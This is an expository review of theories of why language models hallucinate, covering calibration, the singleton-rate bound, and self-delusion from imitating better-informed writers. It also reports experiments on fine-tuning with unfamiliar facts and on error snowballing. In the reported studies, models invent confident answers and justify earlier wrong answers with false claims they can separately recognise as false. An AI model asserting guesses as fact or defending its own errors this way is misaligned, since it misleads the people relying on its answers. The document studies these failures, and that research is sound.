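# Theories of why language models hallucinate

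## What a theory of hallucination has to explain

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or that nothing in their data supports. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations. Mostly since 2023, they have attempted to derive hallucinations from assumptions about how a model learns, what data it sees, how much it can store and how people grade its answers.

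In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three assistants on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a closed-end fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for more context. Yet such models rarely misspell a word and seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. A theory of hallucination has to explain both why models invent answers like these and why they make so few mistakes of the other kinds.

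### Text as a probability distribution

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over pieces of text. Nobody can list every possible text, so the model works in steps. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole:

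p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

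In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue that generating text one token at a time adds no statistical error of its own, even though a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something. Their reason is that any distribution over whole documents can be expressed as next-token probabilities. This argument leaves out computational limits, and a real network with limited computing power might still produce an opening that it cannot complete correctly.

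Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the log loss. For a text x the loss is −log p̂(x), and its average over the distribution p from which the training text comes is the cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

A language model's training loss on a token, measured in bits, is 1 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, about 6.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and infinite if it gave zero. Training therefore penalizes a model heavily for ruling out a token that occurs, but only slightly for spreading a little probability over tokens that never do. A model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one, as Kalai and Vempala note, but that result is trivial if "sometimes" means once in a billion, so a theory has to explain how often models hallucinate.

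This first stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. That is a different skill from asserting things accurately. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended, but a system that makes up whole sentences of this kind will almost always produce false ones.

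Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual steps. Developers first train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that a second model, fitted to human preferences, rates highly. Many of the theorems are about base models. The PGGB answers came from finished assistants, so a theorem about base models cannot explain them without a further argument about what post-training leaves unchanged.

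### Calibration

Several of the theories rely on calibration, a notion that the statistician A. P. Dawid introduced in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure they use.

Calibration is a weak demand. A forecaster who gives the average annual chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. The unit being calibrated also matters. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word and write mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore apply calibration to pieces of information. They group the claims a model generates by the probability it gives them, and the model is calibrated if its total probability for each group matches the share those claims have in real text.

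Why expect a base model to be calibrated at all? There is a short argument from the log loss. Take a group T of texts that makes up a share p(T) of real text and a share p̂(T) of the model's output. Multiply the model's probability for each text in T by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1 the slope of the loss is

dL/ds = p̂(T) − p(T)

Suppose the group makes up 30% of real text and the model gives it 20%. The slope of the loss is then −0.1, so raising s a little lowers the loss, and training has not finished. At a minimum, the two percentages are equal. Kalai and colleagues apply this argument to the texts whose probability under the model exceeds a threshold. It is convincing for that group, because a model needs only its own probabilities to make the adjustment. The algebra would also hold for the group of all true statements, but a model could raise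 their probability only if it could pick them out, and whether it can is in doubt. Low log loss is therefore a good reason to expect calibration but a much weaker reason to expect truth.

Measurements on GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023 fit the argument. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and it was less so after reinforcement learning. However, these measurements cover calibration over the letters A to D, so they provide little direct evidence about free text.

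### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for content that the source document does not support, even if the content is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) still gave the standard definition as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". When people began asking general assistants open questions, there was often no source document, and the word came to mean a false claim about the world.

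Huang and colleagues distinguish failures of factuality from failures of faithfulness. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is a failure of factuality. A summary that places the source of the Nile in "mountain ranges", when the original document places it in the Great Lakes region, is a failure of faithfulness. The two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. Researchers in summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while those in general question answering might call it correct.

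Most of the theorems concern claims about the world rather than summaries of a given document. Kalai and Vempala explain that this is because one can check a summary against its source and discard whatever does not match. There is therefore no statistical reason why models must produce unfaithful summaries, though this does not explain why they still do.

Theorists define hallucination differently even for claims about the world. Kalai and Vempala count a claim as a fact if it has positive probability in the true distribution, and as a hallucination otherwise. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assume a ground-truth function that gives the one correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, represent the truth as a set of valid strings, called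 the target language, and count any string outside it as a hallucination. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat the model as a membership test that takes a statement and returns its confidence that the statement is among the known facts. A hallucination is then a false positive, meaning high confidence in a non-fact.

These differences affect whether the answer "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. For Kalai and Vempala it is harmless, because they count an empty claim among the facts. For Xu and colleagues it is a hallucination whenever the ground truth supplies an answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reasonably objects that an admission of ignorance should not simply count as a wrong answer. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates,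 so they also require breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid text.

Theories also disagree about which statements count as hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala count a true statement that never appeared in training as a fact. Guo and Li adopt the closed-world assumption, under which every statement outside the known facts counts as false, so high confidence in the same statement would be an error. Xu and colleagues count "1 + 1 = 3" as a hallucination, like any other mistake. Kalavasis and colleagues say in a footnote that neither miscalculations nor errors copied from the training data are hallucinations, but their formal model only sorts strings into valid and invalid, so it cannot make either exception.

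Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination presupposes a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world is available to the model, and a policy for when sources conflict. This is a useful checklist, but their further claim, that hallucination proper is an inaccurate internal picture of the world, is harder to reconcile with their formal definition. They want to exclude cases where a model has been uncertain all along and has learned to sound confident anyway. But the formal definition depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, so it doesn't distinguish a bluff from an honest mistake, and the PGGB answers could be either.

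In both of their papers, Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute by proving their results for an arbitrary set of errors. The same theorem therefore covers misspellings and invented birthdays, so something else has to explain why models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays.

The word "hallucination" is itself disputed. In psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model answering a question perceives nothing. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports a proposal by Smith and colleagues to use "confabulation" instead, the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers "shameless guesses" because, as *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that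 this does not describe next-token training, where the penalty grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. The objection is correct for base models, but whether "guess" is the right word for a finished assistant depends on how developers score its answers later. "Hallucination" is now too well established to replace, and using it does not commit anyone to a theory.

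### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Nearly every theory makes some use of a natural explanation for why language models invent birthdays but spell correctly. A systematic fact follows from a rule that a learner can pick up from examples. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523, which doesn't need to appear in the training text because enough other inequalities teach the rule. Spelling works in much the same way. An arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, doesn't follow from other facts, so knowing a million birthdays doesn't help someone name a stranger's.

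In Kalai and colleagues' formal model, each question c has a set R_c of possible answers. The correct answer is chosen uniformly at random from R_c, independently of the answers to all other questions. If a question asks for a birthday in a fixed format, R_c has 365 members, 364 of which are wrong.

Whether a fact is arbitrary or systematic only partly predicts whether models get it right. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary, but it appears in so many texts that models seldom miss it. Counting letters is systematic, but DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, because it receives the word as tokens, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. References to books and articles are even harder to explain. They are arbitrary, and authors and publishers repeat them across the web, yet models have been notorious for inventing them.

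### What would make a good explanation

The birthday case shows what a theory of hallucination needs. It needs an idealised learner, in this case one that minimises log loss, and a set of assumptions, here that the training text contains no errors, birthdays are arbitrary, and this person's birthday never appears. The theory should then show that errors follow. Leaving aside leap years and refusals, the learner does best by giving each date a probability of 1/365, and a date sampled from that distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. Some possible observation must also count against the theory. Evidence against this account would include a model that kept returning one wrong date with near certainty, or that got Einstein's birthday wrong as often as a stranger's. The account already fails to cover invented references, a limit that Kalai and Vempala concede for their more general theorem,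 which ties the rate of error to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

Theorems in this field also prove different kinds of claims, but public discussion tends to treat them all as showing that hallucination is "inevitable".

Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on the error rate under their assumptions. They explicitly warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since it applies to calibrated models and post-training can give up calibration. A lower bound may also explain only part of the observed error rate. If a theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 5% and a model's rate is 40%, the other 35 percentage points need a different explanation.

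Xu and colleagues prove that for any computable language model, there is some ground truth that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. They don't establish how often people would ask those questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice must come from the data or the algorithm.

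Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable comes from different definitions of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues write that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, using a question-and-answer database and a calculator and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues, who argue that hallucination is inevitable, would count each of those refusals as a hallucination if the question has an answer.

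A causal explanation requires more than either kind of proof. It has to show that the condition the theorem relies on also causes the errors in real models. Researchers can test this by changing that condition, for example by repeating rare facts in the training data or scoring a wrong answer below a refusal, and then counting the errors again.

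## 2021: Imitating writers who know more than the model

People write about things they have seen, looked up or worked out, but a language model learns only from what they wrote. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that this gap is enough to make even a model that predicts perfectly produce unsupported claims. They mainly studied machines that learn to act by copying experts, and treated language models as one case.

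### The two boxes

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A learner watches many rounds of this but never hears the tip. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box the expert opens:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

As a spectator the learner does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

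P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and the learner correctly predicts a prize, because this expert never misses.

When the learner plays, it has no tip, so it imitates the expert by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it picks box 1 and updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain of box 2 if it had picked that instead. Half the time it will find the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this unfounded certainty self-delusion.

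The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. A coin toss caused the learner's choice. The correct calculation treats that choice as an intervention, written do(a), and drops the factor P(a | θ):

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

The learner still opens the wrong box half the time. It just isn't sure of itself beforehand.

Experience may not soon correct the false certainty. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and treats that as an expert's choice. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one rival, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so even a losing play doubles them. In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator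 played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times in all, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on machine 2 in another run and found machine 1 in a third. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it ended on machine 1 in all three runs.

### From boxes to birth dates

Suppose a model is writing the biography of someone whose birth date never appeared in its training text. Biographers look dates up, so θ here is the date. The model samples "3 July", which becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words. In the training text, an author who gave a birth date nearly always knew it. The model is therefore likely to continue as an informed author would, perhaps giving the person's star sign or age at graduation, rather than admit that the date was a guess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024)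 gives the example of a model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats the guess as fact.

In a conversation, a model should treat only the person's words as evidence about hidden facts, not its own. However, a standard language model receives both as the same kind of token.

This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's later argument that generating text one token at a time adds no statistical error of its own. A model that samples a whole biography in effect draws a birth date at random, then writes what an informed author would write if that date were right. The star sign is wrong because the date is wrong, and sampling token by token adds no further error. Self-delusion does extra damage when something outside the model could correct it, such as a user's objection or a search result, because the model is falsely certain of what it has written and gives the new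 evidence too little weight.

### Copying a better-informed demonstrator

Leo Gao made a closely related argument in 2021 about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to give high probability to whatever human demonstrators did. Let h be something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. The best possible imitation is then

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, weighted by its probability, and then acting as if one had observed it. The guess is therefore worded as confidently as an observed fact, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. The model also generates too few questions, because it copies the rate at which better-informed people ask them.

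If the model knows more than the people it imitates, the error reverses. A perfect imitator asks for information it doesn't need, ignores what it has and answers as badly as the person would. Either error can come from a difference in skill, without any secret fact. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit without the skill will get sums wrong.

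The argument applies to post-training on human-written answers. A labeller may write a true answer that relies on a fact the base model lacks. Gao worries that the model then learns little about the fact itself and instead learns to make claims without the knowledge to support them.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture, for which they cite Gao among others. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

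The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes they did a lot. Across all the runs, accuracy on new questions, in per cent, roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the share of training examples that were known and that the model had fitted, and U is the same for unknown ones. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% on facts it had reliably known if training stopped early, and 55.8% after 50 passes.

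That drop doesn't quite match Gao's prediction, which concerns confident answers about facts a model lacks. Here the model lost access to facts it had. A variant of the experiment comes closer to testing his argument. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 34% of all questions, slightly below the 38.8% for the model trained to answer everything. Wrong answers, however, fell from about 61% of all questions to 21%.

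In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose that when a model can't work out the answers to a group of training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common in that group. They call this a "blind guess" because it ignores the question. They predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

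To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half each. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. In a control where all four letters were equally common as answers to unfamiliar questions, predictions moved towards 25% each. On trivia questions, a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, the model's refusals were no longer related to what it knew. This resembles Gao's converse case, because the demonstrators' professed ignorance was unrelated to the model's.

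This is good evidence for Gao's argument, because the researchers changed only the answers to unfamiliar training questions and the model's errors changed to match. They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining determined whether the model guessed.

Both studies used models from 2023, and few developers would make 50 passes over their data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by training newer Qwen and Llama models, by default for three passes. They invented people with birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities so that they could control which facts were new. When every fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on other types also fell. A few new facts did more harm when the training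 data included no known facts of the same type. The models also gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. This fits the blind guess well, since a model that neglects the name has only the form of the question to go on. Adding a small number of known facts late in training reversed much of the damage.

Another experiment is closer still to the two boxes, because the expert and the learner are the same model and differ only in their input. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model mathematics problems with and without the full solution. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per response without the solution and 8.8 times with it. Responses written with the solution were much shorter, but even per thousand tokens, such words were about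 a third as common in them.

The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses, either guided or unguided. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. Training on unguided responses lowered the score to 51.0%, and training on guided ones lowered it to 20.2%. Since every training response was correct, the harm came from imitating the manner of someone who had seen the solution, or perhaps just from the brevity that came with it. But *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that showing the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms but helped ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

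### Defending an earlier error

Self-delusion also implies that a model will build on its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were usually wrong, and then justified the wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a separate session it answered that 13 is not a factor. When asked about their false supporting claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as incorrect and GPT-4 identified 87%.

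The low accuracy means little, because the correct answer was the same throughout each set, so a bias towards one word could have caused it. The recognition rates are better evidence, since they show that missing knowledge can't explain most of the false claims. The case resembles Gao's calculator. A person who writes "No, it isn't prime" has usually found a factor already, but the model wrote "No" without doing the division. Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers, though about 95% of the remaining failures contained claims of this kind.

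These results come from early assistants and may have another explanation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between sequences of words, which become stronger when a prompt contains a false premise or a wrong answer is repeated. This explanation involves no inference about an informed author.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, came close to testing Ortega's calculation directly. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information, so its confidence should not have changed, but it rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all conditions, including those with advice from a supposed second model, Gemma changed its answer 13.1%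 of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. On an easy task where the researchers swapped in a wrong answer, the model usually corrected it, so simple copying doesn't explain the effect.

One of their findings goes against the theory, which predicts that self-delusion makes a learner give too little weight to contrary evidence. Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes, even when its own answer was visible. Chat models may have learned to yield to objections in post-training, an effect the two-box model leaves out.

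Errors can also spread when no fact is hidden from the model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They rewrote the conversation's history to control how many earlier totals were wrong. More past errors led to more new ones, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that did almost perfectly when the history contained no errors. The models could see everything they needed for the sum, so Ortega's argument applies only if the hidden variable is the writer's competence. Many mistakes in a text are good evidence that its writer is careless, and a good predictor will continue the text with more mistakes. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

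Snowballing persists in longer answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims by Qwen3 models and found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and up to 1.71 times as likely in larger ones. Differences in difficulty between subjects could explain some of this pattern. He looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can vary within an answer too. His headline claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, because on one of his tests the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. Larger models make fewer first mistakes, though their risk of another mistake rises more after the first.

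### When the argument lapses

The argument applies only when the demonstrator sees a variable that affects what they write and that the model can't infer from its training or the context. Ortega and colleagues say that the delusion becomes negligible when the context reveals enough about that variable. For example, a model can get a person's birth date from a biography in the prompt, and it can learn Einstein's from its training text. The argument also requires that the writers knew the fact themselves. Historians who don't know when a medieval merchant was born write "around 1340", and a model that imitates them will hedge too.

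A larger model or more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the argument already assumes perfect prediction, but training a model on the results of its own actions does. Douglas and colleagues built a game around a padlock with 15 switches, in which ten settings of the code never changed and five varied from game to game. They trained a small model on games by experts who knew the code. The model learned that flipping the last switches opens the lock, so it predicted success even after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures. The gap between its predictions and the true outcomes, measured as a divergence between probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had become much better at predicting failure, but its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The researchers could mark failures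 easily because they knew every code, whereas someone would have to look up an obscure birth date to check a chatbot's answer.

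## 2023: Calibrated models and facts seen only once

The two-box argument explains why a model's guesses sound informed, but not how often a model has to guess. Kalai and Vempala estimated this frequency in a paper they first posted in November 2023. Under certain assumptions, a calibrated base model must hallucinate at a rate close to the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If a fifth of the documents each contain a fact found in no other document, about a fifth of what the model generates should be false.

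### A world chosen at random

The theory starts with a huge but finite list of statements, such as every possible claim about who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. A world is a probability distribution p over this list, chosen at random, that gives how likely people are to write down each statement. The statements with positive probability under p are the facts, F, and the rest are hallucinations, H. The training data are n independent draws from p, with one statement per document. A learning algorithm turns the data into a model g, another distribution over the same list. The hallucination rate is g(H), the probability that a statement sampled from the model is false.

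Kalai and Vempala pick the world at random because, for any single fixed world, some algorithm ignores its data and happens to output exactly the right facts. When many worlds are possible, an algorithm can do well only by using its data. In one of their examples, they randomly pick N statements from the list to be the facts, put them in random order and give the i-th a frequency proportional to 1/i, so a few facts are very common and most are rare.

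### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose ten documents contain one statement each: A, B, A, C, A, D, B, A, E and B. The probability that an eleventh contains a new statement is called the missing mass. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate it from the sample alone, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of statements that occur exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. Here C, D and E occur once, so the estimate is 3/10.

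This works because any one of the ten documents can be treated as a new draw, since they all come from the same distribution. A document set aside in this way is new if its statement appears in none of the other nine. That is true of the documents containing C, D and E, which are three of the ten. The singleton rate is therefore a fair estimate of the chance of seeing something new after nine documents. The chance after ten is nearly the same, since on average the singleton rate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n.

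The estimate works for any distribution, but it needs a large sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass lies within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the singleton rate, where n is the sample size. For δ = 0.05, that margin is about 2 when n = 10, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.063 when n = 10,000 and 0.006 when n is a million.

### From unseen statements to false ones

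U is the set of statements that never appear in the training data. If we group statements by the probability a perfectly calibrated model assigns them, each group has the same total probability under the model as under p. If no group contains both seen and unseen statements, the model's total probability for U equals the missing mass, p(U).

Mixed groups complicate this, because the model divides a group's total probability equally among its members. If a group has 100 seen statements and ten million unseen ones, nearly all its probability goes to the unseen ones, which makes hallucination more likely. If a group has 100 seen statements and one unseen one, probability shifts from the unseen statement to known facts, but no more than that statement had under p. This amount is tiny when the list is very long, because Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements have the same expected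 probability.

Suppose falsehoods outnumber facts by at least e^m to one, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most e^(−m). The model can't favour the true ones, so almost all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. On average, at most e^(−m) of its output is both unseen and true.

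Combining these steps gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of world and training data,

g(H) ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Miscalibration is roughly the share of the model's probability that would have to move for every group total to match. The term with m covers new truths and mixed groups, each contributing at most e^(−m) on average. Dividing by δ turns those averages into a guarantee. The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

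With a singleton rate of 0.20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(6 × ln 120 / 10,000), or about 0.054. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the sparsity term is only 0.00006. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates at least 14.6% of the time, with 95% probability. A miscalibration of 0.10 reduces this lower bound to 4.6%, and a miscalibration of 0.15 removes it. With a million documents and the same singleton rate, the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model rises to 19.5%.

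The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so it predicts different hallucination rates for different subjects. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound does little to explain invented references, since most references appear many times. In *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, Kalai describes the Good–Turing estimate for references as small. He and Vempala suspect that models invent references because of limited capacity, since they have to fit so many other facts into their parameters.

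### A calibrated model that does no worse

Kalai and Vempala show that no one can prove a much higher lower bound. They describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate. The model memorises its training data. With probability equal to the singleton rate it outputs a random unseen statement, and otherwise it outputs a random seen one. After the ten-document sample, it would give A, B, C, D and E a probability of 0.14 each and spread the remaining 0.3 over everything else on the list. Its miscalibration is at most the error in the Good–Turing estimate, which is at most 0.063 in the example with 10,000 documents.

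This is a poor language model, since it gives A and C the same probability although A was four times as common. It is sufficient for the proof, but it does not imply that calibrated models hallucinate only at the singleton rate. A model that gives every statement on the list the same probability is also perfectly calibrated, and nearly everything it produces is false.

### How well the assumptions hold

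The theorem depends most on calibration, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their version of it is intractable to measure for many models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related property. They asked a model each question many times, grouped its answers by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated either.

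Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that training removes overconfidence only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. The theorem's premise of calibration therefore looks sound for base models giving short answers, but not for the assistants most people use. An assistant that isn't calibrated isn't necessarily truthful. It may be overconfident, and the theorem doesn't apply to miscalibrated models.

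A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, because the data contain no errors. It also gives no probability to unseen statements, so its miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass and the bound falls to about zero. A miscalibrated model can avoid most hallucinations and still have a low log loss. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its log loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. This increase is small for a long document. Ordinary training would still correct the miscalibration, because reducing the probability of "yay" lowers the loss.

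Sparsity is plausible for lunches and citations, but the familiar example of birthdays is a poor fit. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates for the right one, so at δ = 0.05 the sparsity term is 60/364, or about 0.165. That is more than the 0.146 left over in the worked example, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The sparsity term is even larger for yes/no questions, which have one wrong answer for each right one.

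The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails more often. Knowing what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for her that day. Kalai and Vempala account for this by multiplying the sparsity term by a factor r, which limits how much likelier the most probable unseen statement can be than the average one. For lunches, r can be as large as the number of people times the number of dates, so the bound is useful only if there are vastly more falsehoods than that. If many people eat the same thing every day, r becomes so large that the bound is useless. This is appropriate, because a model can learn people's habits and guess correctly.

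Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that if at most e^(−m) of a model's output can be both new and true, the model can hardly ever discover anything. Yet in 2026 an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in mathematics. Kalai and Vempala could reply that mathematics is systematic and that their theorem covers only arbitrary facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues answer that many discoveries are neither systematic nor arbitrary, because they begin as plausible guesses that the existing data don't settle.

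They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each of which is true with a probability between α and β. Within the frontier, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one false claim for each discovery. The singleton rate then limits both, since the model's expected rate of discovery is at most

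β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

This improves on the original assumption, although nobody knows how to estimate α and β in practice. The researchers also trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to propose chemical formulas and tested it on materials added to a database later. As the share of singletons in the training set rose from 0 to 100%, the share of materials it found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A singleton here was a combination of elements represented by a single material, a looser definition than a statement that occurs once. On unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data, hallucinations increased along with discoveries.

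Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training data to show that models would hallucinate even without errors to copy, and they say that dropping this assumption changes only the notation. The assumption of independent sampling is a bigger problem. Developers remove duplicate documents from their training data, which Kalai and Vempala mention as one reason to expect many singletons, but the Good–Turing argument works only if repeats are left in. If a developer deleted every repeat of a statement, the singleton rate would be 100% whatever the missing mass.

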